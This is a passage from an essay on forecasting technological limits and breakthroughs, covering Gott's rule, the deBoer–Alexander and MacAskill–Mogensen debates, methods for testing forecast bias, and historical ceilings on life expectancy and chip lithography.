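The rule also requires a random observation, and people do not study trends at random. Gott would not use his rule at a wedding to predict the length of the marriage, because the guests have come to see its beginning. People similarly pay attention to AI because its progress is striking. If they started paying attention soon after the trend took off, the rule would underestimate how much longer the trend will last. But yearly gains on a logistic curve are largest at the inflection point, so people drawn by impressive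 gains may be more likely to be looking just as growth is about to slow. It isn't clear which effect is stronger for AI.

The forecaster also has to choose a starting date. Alexander uses 2019 but says that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017. Counting from 2017 would reduce the chance of the trend ending within two years from 22 to 18 per cent. Counting from 2012, when neural networks made a sudden advance in image recognition, would reduce it to about 13 per cent, and counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would raise it to 33 per cent. Each date marks the start of a real development, so a forecaster who doesn't know which development matters has no single value of T to put into the formula.

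### The case against a breakthrough in our lifetimes

Gott used the Copernican principle to predict that things would last, but in the abstract of his *Nature* paper he also concluded that we are unlikely to colonize the Galaxy. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer made a similar argument against people who expect AI to transform civilization soon. He took the human species to be about 250,000 years old and assumed that it would last another 50,000. A long human life covers 100 of those 300,000 years, which he gave as 0.33 per cent. He argued that it would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period in human history fell within our lifetimes. He accepted that some period could be special, but wanted extraordinary evidence before believing that his own was, especially since people tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time.

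Alexander, whom deBoer had named among the offenders, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He pointed out that 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033 per cent, ten times the figure deBoer had given. His main objection was that the calculation treats all years as equally likely to contain the event. That is reasonable for asteroid strikes, but a new apocalyptic weapon was far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in a century of the Stone Age. Alexander added that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, within deBoer's lifetime, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a warning of American missiles was real.

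Alexander suggested that events might instead be spread evenly over people, or over technological and economic progress. The results vary widely.

| What the event is spread evenly over | Share falling in deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|
| Years of human history | 0.03% |
| People who have ever lived | 7% |
| Growth in world output, in dollars | 66% |
| Growth in world output, counting each doubling equally | 20% |
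| Growth in productivity, counting each doubling equally | 15% |

The 7 per cent is the share of all humans who have ever lived who are alive now, a figure deBoer had also given. It suits questions like whether the greatest playwright in history is alive today. Alexander thought the measures of progress were better suited to inventions. He also thought each doubling should count equally, because a tenfold rise in crop yields matters more than a later 1 per cent rise that adds more bushels. His best guess was a 15 per cent chance that the most exciting technological advance so far had happened in deBoer's lifetime.

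He then estimated the chance of a singularity, which he defined, following the economist Robin Hanson, as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubled the 15 per cent to get a chance of about 30 per cent in a lifetime.

This last step is fragile because it estimates how often revolutions occur per unit of progress from only two cases and assumes that the next lifetime will contain as much progress as the last. Alexander did not put much weight on the number. He compared it to the 0.05 per cent prior chance of being born in Los Angeles, which you should abandon once you see the Hollywood sign through the hospital window. But his argument still undermines the original 0.03 per cent. The figures in the table all describe the same lifetime, yet the largest is about 2,000 times the smallest, so the presumption that we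 live at an ordinary time is of little use until someone specifies what it is ordinary relative to.

In his rejoinder, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer argued that people are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones. He added that Alexander's reasoning would have given people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s just as much reason to think their own times extraordinary. But deBoer also follows the economist Robert Gordon in treating the period from about 1870 to 1970 as a century of exceptional change, so by his own account the people of the 1910s would have been right. Someone who had applied the temporal Copernican principle in 1910 would have doubted a transformation already under way.

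DeBoer made a stronger argument when he said that progress has slowed since 1970. An American taken from 1910 to 1960 would have found indoor plumbing, electricity, refrigerators and cars in most households, while one taken from 1960 to 2010 would have found better versions of the same things. By deBoer's figures, the share of babies who died in their first year fell from about 15 per cent in the 1910s to 2.6 per cent in 1960 and 0.6 per cent in 2010. If progress has already slowed, he asked, why should it not slow further? This is a fair challenge to the assumption that the next lifetime will be as eventful as the last. It would lower Alexander's 30 per cent, though not to anything like 0.03 per cent, because progress since 1970 has still been very fast compared with the Stone Age.

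By 2026, deBoer's case rested more on evidence about AI itself. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, he accepted that AI had changed how programmers write software, but argued that it worked only on screens, while the great improvements in human life came from physical things such as water pipes and penicillin. He also observed that economic growth was still about 2 per cent a year. These claims about what the technology can do could be correct even if the argument from 300,000 years were worthless.

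### Is this the most influential time in history?

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) tests the more precise claim that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He calls a time influential if a person can do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, instead of investing them for later. The claim he tests differs from the claim that a technological revolution is coming, because people could live through a revolution without having much power to affect the long-term future. But many of those who expect advanced AI soon also believe that it will determine that future, so they are committed to both claims.

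MacAskill starts from the *self-sampling assumption*, under which people should reason as though they were a random member of the whole population. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would require evidence about ten million times more likely if one is among the million most influential than if one is not. Statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 100 decisive, and a clinical trial that just reaches the usual significance threshold provides a ratio of about 3.

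People often come to believe very improbable things on ordinary evidence, such as the exact order of a pack of cards they have just seen dealt. MacAskill's answer is that this claim is also "fishy". It is like seeing the cards come out in perfect order, which makes us suspect that nobody shuffled them. If we seem to be living at the most important moment ever, our reasoning has probably gone wrong, because nearby events are easier to notice than distant ones. His example is Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in ancient China, who called the chance to conquer the rival states "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (Qin did go on to unify China, so Li Si was at least right that the moment mattered.)

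MacAskill also argues from past trends. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and held moral beliefs that we now reject, so we could have done more good with that person's money. Knowledge has improved since then and should keep improving, so later generations will probably be better placed than we are. He concludes that people who want to help the long-term future should generally invest their resources.

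In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's prior is far too low because it assumes that the enormous future population will exist. Many people who think this is a pivotal time think so because humanity might soon die out. The prior should therefore average over futures with small populations as well as large ones.

The prior is your chance of being the most influential person, averaged across possible futures, or E(1/N), where N is the population. Suppose the future will contain either 10 people or 1,000, with equal probability. Your chance is 1/10 in one future and 1/1,000 in the other, which averages to about 5 per cent. Dividing 1 by the average population of 505, which is 1/E(N), would wrongly give 0.2 per cent. Mogensen calculates that if there is even a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is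 the last, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

This correction raises the prior only to about one in 77,000. To reach one in ten, a forecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8,600. But that prior is for an individual. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this generation is the last, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it is more influential than any later one. The choice between counting people and counting generations matters here as much as the choice of measure did in Alexander's table.

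Mogensen also finds a tension between MacAskill's two arguments. The argument from past trends implies that we are more influential than everyone before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so by MacAskill's method the prior probability that we are among the million most influential of them is at most one in 100,000. Yet MacAskill accepts that we are, on fairly ordinary historical evidence. If such evidence can overcome a low prior about the past, it is harder to rule out that it could do the same for the future.

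In Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky argues instead that we already know our time is strange. The world economy cannot keep growing at its recent rate for even another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not have enough atoms to support it. The current fast growth must therefore be a brief phase that ends in stagnation, collapse or further acceleration. Karnofsky also draws a timeline of the galaxy over billions of years. He thinks humanity or its successors might begin to spread through the galaxy this century. A more conservative person might expect this to take 100,000 years, but the difference is less than a pixel wide on his timeline. Both views place us extraordinarily close to the moment when an almost lifeless galaxy begins to fill up.

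MacAskill calls fast growth the strongest argument for an unusually influential present. He calculates that after 10,000 years of 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. But he points out that this makes only the next few thousand years special, and is no reason to favour this century over a later one. Karnofsky's timeline has the same limitation. It fits 100,000 years, or a thousand centuries, inside one pixel, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Karnofsky's argument does answer deBoer's demand for extraordinary evidence that we live in an unusual era. But to place the breakthrough in this century, Cold Takes relies on separate forecasts of AI progress, which gave roughly a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2060.

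### How one premise leads to both conclusions

The geyser example shows how the two uses of the principle are related. Gott's rule applies to waiting times as well as to trends, because a wait for an eruption is the continued absence of one. DeBoer's argument essentially applies the rule to a very long wait. If humans have gone 250,000 years without a transformation of the kind he doubts, the chance that one arrives in the next 100 years is 100/250,100, or 0.04 per cent, which is close to his corrected figure.

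Suppose AI will cross some capability threshold if and only if the current trend lasts three more years. A forecaster could apply the rule to any of three things that have continued until now.

| What has continued so far | Age in years | Chance of three more years | Implied chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaling trend, since 2019 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| Work on machine intelligence without crossing the threshold, since Turing's 1950 paper | 76 | 96% | 4% |
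| Human history without crossing the threshold | 250,000 | 99.999% | 0.001% |

All three rows are based on the same formula and the same assumption that now is an ordinary moment, but they give incompatible answers about the same event. The present cannot be an ordinary moment in every series it belongs to. If 2026 is a typical year of the scaling trend, it is a very unusual year of human history, since almost every other year had no computers. The forecaster's conclusion therefore depends on the reference class, with one choice implying that the trend will not stop now and another that the breakthrough will not come now.

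The dispute about influence had the same problem. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a prior, related to the one in Jeffreys's tram puzzle, that makes early people more likely to be the most influential. MacAskill rejected it partly because its results depend so heavily on the reference class, but his own method also requires choosing a population.

One reasonable test of a reference class is whether the event could have happened at every moment in it. Nobody could have built a thinking machine in the Stone Age, so we can learn almost nothing about the next three years from the quarter of a million years in the last row. One of deBoer's readers made a similar point about nuclear weapons, comparing deBoer's argument to quoting the low rate of plane crashes after a wing has fallen off.

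The choice between the other two rows is harder. The 70 per cent figure assumes that the trend leads to the threshold. Someone who doubts this, perhaps because the trend measures performance on tests that leave out an essential skill, has reason to prefer the count from 1950. Even that count implies a 28 per cent chance of crossing the threshold within 30 years and an even chance within 76, so it does not support "never". A forecaster who thought the two rows equally plausible would put the chance of crossing the threshold within three years at about 37 per cent, and could improve on that estimate only by finding out whether the trend leads there.

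## How can past cases be used to test for the bias?

Arguments about whether the present is an ordinary moment depend heavily on the choice of reference class, but researchers can check old forecasts against what happened next. If presence bias is common, the limits people forecast in the past should cluster just above the level technology had reached at the time, and technology should since have passed many of them. Past breakthroughs should also have arrived later than people forecast. Testing both predictions requires only simple calculations, but the choice of cases matters more than the arithmetic.

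### Choosing and recording the claims

The tester should write a rule for which claims count before looking up how any of them turned out. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, looked for works published between 1990 and 2000 that forecast the military technology of 2020. They left out works with few technical details or no clear date. From the five remaining sources, which included a think-tank report and an adventure novel, they extracted 81 statements, such as that a tank munition would be laser-guided. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements independently and could give partial credit. A technology counted as available if someone had built and qualified an actual system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally.

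Kott and Perconti judged the overall accuracy to be "quite high". But their sample provides little evidence about the premature-limit error, because the statements were about what would exist by 2020, not what would remain out of reach. They also made scoring easier by turning qualified statements, such as a claim that a technology was possible if research went well, into unqualified predictions. This discarded the forecasters' stated confidence.

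Testing forecasts of limits requires predictions that something will *not* happen, and collections of these are rare. Kott and Perconti mention one from 1981 on 18 possible developments in mental health care. The forecasters expected nine to occur and nine not to, and 13 of the 18 predictions were judged correct in 2011.

For each claim, the tester should record the facts in this table, which uses an invented example.

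| What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Date of the claim | 2000 |
| Best level reached by then | 100 units, up from 25 in 1990 |
| Stated limit | 150 units within ten years |
| Stated confidence | 90% |
| Later record | 159 units in 2004, 320 in 2010 |

The level at the time should come from figures the forecaster could have seen, because later researchers may revise those figures. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026), a finance paper, recommends keeping an unalterable ledger of forecasts that records the vintage of the data behind each one.

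Many claims will be too vague to enter in such a table. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it difficult, partly because many were too imprecise to judge. He considered scoring a set of forecasts himself but decided the results would probably not justify the effort. A tester who drops vague claims should report how many there were, since the precise ones may not be typical.

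### Three measures and three simple rules

The first measure is the ratio of the stated limit to the current level, which shows how closely the forecaster tied the limit to the present. In the invented example it is 150/100, or 1.5. The second is the number of years until technology passed the limit, which is four here.

The third is the signed error in doublings:

error = log₂(level reached / level claimed)

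The tester should measure the level reached at the same interval after every claim, so that older claims do not look worse just because technology has had longer to pass them. In the example, the result after ten years is log₂(320/150), or about 1.1, which means the technology went a little more than one doubling beyond its supposed limit.

A positive error means that a limit was premature. A negative error does not count against a limit, because a ceiling of 150 could be correct even if machines have only reached 120. But if the forecast was that technology would reach a given level by a given date, a negative error means that the technology fell short, as happens with an imminent-arrival error. For costs, the tester can use the inverse of the price, so that halving the price counts as one doubling. A percentage of correct answers cannot keep doubling, so it is better to count how many times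 the error rate halves.

Testing for the bias requires the sign of each error, meaning whether the forecast was too early or too late, and many accuracy studies leave it out. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a significant effect. According to Kott and Perconti, the study counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast could be six years early or late. About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones. But a 14 per cent success rate could result from forecasts that were mostly too early, mostly too late or scattered in both directions.

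A large error is not enough to show bias either, because some technologies are hard to forecast by any method. The tester should compare each claim with three rules that need no expertise:

- *No change* assumes that the level will stay at 100. Its error after ten years is log₂(320/100), or 1.7 doublings.
- *Continued trend* assumes that the level will keep doubling every five years, as it did in the 1990s, and so reach 400. Its error is −0.3 doublings.
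- *Lindy's law*, in Gott's version, gives the chance that the trend will last long enough to pass the limit. At the old rate this takes 2.9 years, and the trend is ten years old, so the chance is 10/12.9, or 77 per cent.

The forecaster had given the same event a 10 per cent chance. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The forecaster scores 0.81 and Lindy's law 0.05. Continued trend would score 0 here because it gives the event a 100 per cent chance, but it would score 1 whenever a trend failed, so the tester needs to average over many cases. Forecasters who beat all three rules probably knew something useful about their technology. If forecasters' limits did worse than Lindy's law, their expertise did not make up for the weight they gave the present.

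### Twelve invented limits

In another invented example, a tester collects twelve limits that engineers stated between 1980 and 2000. Each engineer was 90 per cent confident that technology would not pass the limit within 20 years. If that confidence was justified, technology should have passed about 1.2 of the limits (12 × 0.1), but it passed nine. If the cases were independent, the chance of nine or more is roughly one in six million, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

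The result depends on whether the limits are independent. Suppose they came in four groups of three, and each group depended on a single assumption about a manufacturing process. The tester would then effectively have four cases, three of which had failed. The chance of at least three failures in four is about one in 270, which is still strong evidence of overconfidence but much weaker than one in six million.

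Engineers can be overconfident about limits without having presence bias. If the nine limits that failed were mostly between 1.2 and 2 times the level reached at the time, the engineers had placed them close to the present, but if they were 50 times that level, the engineers had underestimated progress without treating the present as special. We also can't tell from the count why the engineers were wrong, since anchoring or a wish to sound cautious could produce the same numbers.

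Nine failures in twelve cases also do not show that the next stated limit has a 75 per cent chance of failing. The three limits that held may have been based on physics, and the nine that failed on familiarity with current machines. If so, a new limit based on physics should be compared with the three that held.

Arrival claims can be tested by checking for predicted breakthroughs that failed to appear. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" meant even an 80 per cent chance, about 80 should have succeeded. Kott and Perconti report that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared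 with less than half in other fields, so a test of the computing forecasts alone would have found little sign of excessive optimism.

### Hindcasting

Few old claims are precise, but researchers can test simple forecasting rules on the technologies' historical records. In a *hindcast*, they hide all data after some past date, make a forecast from the rest and score it against what actually happened. They can repeat this for every suitable date in a series.

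Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, using records 10 to 39 years long. They compared six formulas. Their generalised version of Moore's law has cost falling by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law has cost falling as a power of cumulative production, x, so that each doubling of everything made so far reduces cost by the same percentage:

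cost = B · x^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two should perform similarly if production grows exponentially, because cumulative production then rises by a constant factor each year and Wright's law, like Moore's, makes cost fall by a constant percentage. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in production in almost every case. They dropped one of the six formulas because it forecast badly despite matching past data well, a failure that a hindcast can expose.

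The forecasts became less accurate further into the future. Nagy and colleagues also chose technologies by the availability of records, requiring at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which probably excluded many technologies that failed early. Their measure, the cost of one unit, does not capture changes in quality, although a modern transistor may perform very differently from an old one.

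Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a similar collection to measure how far such forecasts miss. For each forecast, they took six years of cost data, calculated the average yearly change on a logarithmic scale and extended it from the latest value. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. In their basic model, the expected squared error is proportional to

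τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes, which here is five. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate over time, and the second from error in estimating the trend. The formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for 20 years, so a typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years. The actual squared errors were about twice what the basic model predicted, but a version in which successive shocks are correlated fitted well.

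Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts up to 11 years ahead did not significantly overestimate or underestimate progress. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, although they had less data. So the continued-trend rule is a reasonable standard of comparison over a decade, but over longer periods it may be biased towards the imminent-arrival error.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies but dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because these had not clearly become cheaper. This made sense for a study of how improving technologies improve, but they identified those technologies using the complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The final sample therefore leaves out cases like nuclear electricity, where a forecaster who predicted no fall in cost would have been right, and it cannot be used to estimate how often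 "no further progress" is correct.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined performance rather than cost. They gathered about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues and tracked measures such as memory clock speed. For each measure, they defined the frontier as the highest level yet reached by the top 1 per cent of a year's products. They counted a rise of about 26 per cent, or a third of a doubling, as a substantial advance.

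M'Hamdi and Jeong selected 29 measures by hand, and in these, 49 of 63 runs of substantial advances lasted only one year. Over the three years beginning with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79 per cent of the total gain. Part of this pattern comes from the method. The frontier can never fall, so it moves in steps, and a gap in the records can make several years' progress look like one jump. M'Hamdi and Jeong accept that they would need to compare the data with models of smooth progress before concluding that a distinct mechanism produces the jumps.

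They then tried to forecast the advances in 204 measures. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained a statistical model only on earlier years and used it to predict which measures would advance. The basic model used four facts about the frontier's history. Adding 20 facts about products and manufacturers made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also overconfident. Advances it rated 20 to 30 per cent likely occurred only 11 per cent of the time. The catalogues contained no data on prices or sales, so such data may still improve the forecasts.

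Of the 2,393 cases tested, 262 were advances, so a person who always predicted "no substantial advance next year" would have been right 89 per cent of the time while missing every advance. A short hindcast can make this no-change rule look very good, so the tester needs to score it over longer periods and measure the size of its errors as well as their number.

The same research suggests caution about treating a pause as a limit. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, AI and Formula 1 racing. They found long periods without a new record, interrupted by bursts. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next. In their model, if there have been n attempts in total and Q since the last record, the chance of waiting at least w more attempts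 is approximately

n/(n + w) · Q/(Q + w)

The second factor has the same form as Gott's rule, but applies to the pause instead of the trend. If there have been 1,000 attempts and the last 100 set no record, the chance of waiting at least another 100 is 45 per cent. If only the last ten had set no record, it would be 8 per cent. A longer pause is therefore a reason to expect a longer further wait, but it never proves that the record will stand forever. Yin and Wang measure the wait in attempts, so it will last fewer years if more people join the search.

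M'Hamdi and Jeong found only weak support for this pattern in electronics. An advance seemed less likely the more years had passed since the previous one, but the effect was not significant once they allowed for slow changes in how often advances occurred.

### What can produce a false result

The most obvious danger is drawing cases from collections of famous wrong predictions. In the example of the twelve limits, suppose that engineers had stated 120 limits with the same confidence, and the tester had found only the twelve that people still quoted. If the other 108 held, technology passed nine of 120, or 7.5 per cent, and the engineers would have been slightly underconfident. In his article for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser describes the same selectiveness in the debate about long-range forecasting. Writers who think it is feasible list a few forecasts that came true, and sceptics list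 a few that failed badly.

Scoring every forecast in a single publication avoids this problem, but the publication may make only one kind of forecast. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the breakthrough technologies chosen by MIT's *Technology Review* and concludes that the magazine forecast poorly. A list of breakthroughs contains only claims that technologies will arrive, so its failures cannot show how often people wrongly claim that a technology has limits.

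Limits too recent to test fully are harder to handle. Suppose technology passed four of ten limits within ten years, two in the first five years and two in the next five. Three more lasted the full ten years, and the remaining three are five years old and still stand. Counting the recent three as having held gives a failure rate of 40 per cent, while leaving them out gives 57 per cent. The tester can instead count them only for the five years they cover. Eight of the ten limits survived the first five years. Of the five that the tester could follow further, three survived the next five. The chance of surviving all ten years is therefore 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, and the estimated failure rate is 52 per cent. This estimate assumes that recent limits are similar to older ones.

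Statisticians call such incomplete cases *censored*. M'Hamdi and Jeong left out waits that were still running when their records ended, and these are more likely to be long. Kott and Perconti's study has a similar problem. They published their results in 2018, two years before the forecasts fell due, so some of the forecasts they marked as wrong could still have come true.

A large set of forecasts can also contain few independent cases. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts came from only 53 technologies, and their method implies that about a fifth of them came from the 79-year record of American milk costs. Forecasts from the same record share data and often miss for the same reason. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated many datasets with the same overlaps to see how much error chance alone would produce. They also confirmed that giving each technology equal weight did not change their main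 results.

An agency that publishes a forecast every year creates the same difficulty. If it uses one model for 15 years and the model always assumes that growth is about to stop, the 15 failed forecasts are good evidence of a persistent fault in that model, but they all come from one forecaster. A tester who wants to know how common the bias is should therefore count the agency once.

Scenarios need separate treatment because they describe what would happen under stated assumptions, often about government policy. If the government adopts a different policy, the scenario may miss the outcome without being wrong. Farmer and Lafond treat a scenario as a forecast when they apply the label "optimistic forecast" to an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supply 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050. They contrast it with a simple extrapolation in which solar power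 provides 20 per cent of energy consumption by 2027, but caution that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. The two figures also measure different things. Before scoring a scenario as a forecast, the tester needs evidence that its authors expected it to happen.

Finally, later knowledge can leak into a hindcast. *Hindcast* (2026) tests language models on prediction-market questions whose answers are already known, and allows each model to search only an archive frozen at a past date, but a newer model may still have learned the answer during training. Similarly, someone who knows how cheap solar panels became may unknowingly choose a rule that favours them. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* recommends fixing the method first and then testing it on a later period or an independent market that nobody has used. Reanalysing familiar years under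 stricter rules is useful but does not provide new confirmation.

### Moving the argument back ten years

A reader with only one argument to assess and no collection of past cases can still ask whether the same reasoning, applied ten years earlier, would have led to the conclusion that the limit had been reached or that the breakthrough was due. The reader can replace every date and figure in the argument with what people knew then, keep the reasoning unchanged, and compare the conclusion with what happened.

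Two years of slow progress, with each gain costing more than the last, are not enough to show that a technology is near its limit if the same was true ten years ago and the technology has improved eightfold since. By contrast, an engineer who calculated the approximate speed at which ramjets stop working well would have found the same speed ten years earlier, even though aircraft were slower then, because that limit depends on the engine.

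The check also works for predicted breakthroughs. Suppose someone argues that a breakthrough must be close because last year's progress was the largest ever. On an exponential curve, every year's gain is the largest ever, so someone could have made the same argument ten years ago and in every year since.

A conclusion that fails the check may still be true. A limit that people announced too early may be real now, and a breakthrough that was once far off must eventually be close if it happens at all. But anyone defending the conclusion has to point to a relevant change that supports the argument, such as a measured shortage or a new method that works. Differences are easy to find in hindsight, so the defender should also consider whether people ten years ago had an equally convincing reason to think their own time was different.

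Trying several dates helps because a single one might fall in an unusual lull or burst of progress. For a technology that is less than ten years old or changes very quickly, the reader can move the argument back by two or three doublings instead of a fixed number of years.

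## What became of earlier claims that a limit had been reached?

The best-known failed claims of a limit are single remarks, such as Wilbur Wright's guess in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away. He and his brother flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes both men, but it dates the first nuclear reactor to 18 years after Rutherford's remark. A team in Chicago ran the first reactor in 1942, nine years after the remark. The 18-year figure matches 1951, when a reactor first generated electricity.

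Rutherford was talking about experiments that fired particles at atoms and rarely hit a nucleus, and he was right that this was a hopeless way to produce power. Reactors rely on nuclear fission, which nobody discovered until 1938. Both remarks are famous failures, so they are only anecdotes. A series of claims about the same quantity is more useful because it shows whether forecasters repeated the mistake after seeing earlier claims fail.

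### Life expectancy

*Life expectancy* is the average age at which people would die if current death rates at every age stayed the same. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin tried to calculate the highest it could ever reach. Using US figures as a guide, he estimated how far the death rate in each age group could fall without "radical innovations", and arrived at 64.75 years. US life expectancy was then about 57. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Māori women was already 65.93 years in 1921.

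Later researchers proposed higher ceilings, and Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, checked what became of them. Every listed ceiling published from 1928 to 1990 had been exceeded, on average five years after publication. Women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen in almost a straight line for 160 years, by about three months a year, from a little over 45 in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan. Some ceilings published after 1990 still stood in 2002, but Roser (2020) omits this when he repeats the five-year average in *The rise of maximum life expectancy*.

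The 1990 ceiling came from *In search of Methuselah*, in which Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel (1990) calculated that life expectancy at birth could reach 85 only if death rates fell by 55 per cent at all ages. Since even curing the major degenerative diseases would reduce mortality by only 75 per cent, they thought it highly unlikely that life expectancy would exceed 85. They also wrote that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years on average, unless researchers made major breakthroughs in controlling ageing. Japanese women passed this 35-year limit in 1996.

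The limit of 85 years at birth has lasted longer, though women in several countries have passed it. The Star's *Women top last year's global life expectancy rankings* (2026) gives Japanese life expectancy in 2025 as 87.33 years for women and 81.35 for men, a simple average of 84.3. In Hong Kong, which Japan's health ministry lists separately from countries, the figures were 88.73 and 83.27, an average of 86.

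Oeppen and Vaupel explain that most of the gains in life expectancy before 1950 came from lower death rates among the young, and that later gains came increasingly from survival after 65. In 1950, Japanese women aged 65 could expect to live another 13 years, and fewer than one in 1,000 would reach 100. By about 2000, they could expect another 22 years, and one in 20 would reach 100. Researchers who thought death rates in old age were close to a biological minimum had not foreseen this improvement.

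Official forecasters were too cautious as well. In 1997 the Japanese government forecast that life expectancy in 2050 would be 82.95 years for both sexes combined. Japan passed that figure a quarter of a century early.

Oeppen and Vaupel proposed extending the straight line instead, which would take record life expectancy to 100 in about six decades. So far this has been too optimistic. At the old rate, women's life expectancy in the leading country would have reached 90 to 91 by 2025. That is about two years more than in Hong Kong and over three years more than in Japan.

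In 2024, Olshansky and his colleagues found that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of six and a half years since 1990 and that gains were slowing, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Human lifespan might be about to hit a ceiling, experts say*, he describes the result as "exactly as we had predicted". That is generous to the 1990 paper, because one of its limits was exceeded after only six years. The total gain was also fairly large. The data ran from 1990 to 2019, according to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026), so six and a half years is about 0.22 years per year, close to the historical rate of increase in record life expectancy. Olshansky's case rests on the gains having become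 smaller within that period.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) provides further evidence of a slowdown. It examines *cohort* life expectancy, the average length of life of people born in a given year, in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, it rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, which is 37 to 52 per cent lower.

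Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Some had underestimated life expectancy, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. In the Swiss figures, recorded death rates among children under five accounted for 54 per cent of the slowdown, and those among everyone under 20 for 70 per cent. Gains shrank mainly because so few children were still dying that preventing the remaining deaths added little to life expectancy.

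This is a good reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't establish a ceiling. If people were close to a biological maximum, gains should shrink first where life expectancy is highest. Bonnet and colleagues studied 450 regions of Western Europe and found the biggest slowdown where life expectancy was lowest. In the bottom tenth of regions, women's yearly gains in life expectancy fell from 94 days in the 1990s to 39 days in the 2010s. In the top tenth they fell from 60 days to 44, and in the leading region from 56 to 48. Men's gains in the leading region rose. The general slowdown was strongly associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which had become more frequent in parts of Germany and France.

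### Optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned template onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. Smaller circuits run faster and stay cooler, so progress depends on printing finer lines. From 1977, experts confidently predicted that this method, optical lithography, would soon reach its limit and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) draws on interviews with over a hundred people to explain why optical lithography was still dominant 17 years later.

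The experts used a standard formula from optics:

smallest line width = k₁ · wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the quality of the optics, the coating and the manufacturing process. The experts thought that light with a wavelength much below 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) would be hard to use, that the numerical aperture could not exceed about 0.167, and that k₁ was about 1. These values gave a limit of 1.44 microns.

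They had a reason for ruling out bigger lenses. A lens projects a sharp image only within a certain distance of the wafer's surface, and this depth of focus shrinks with the square of the numerical aperture:

depth of focus = 0.5 · wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

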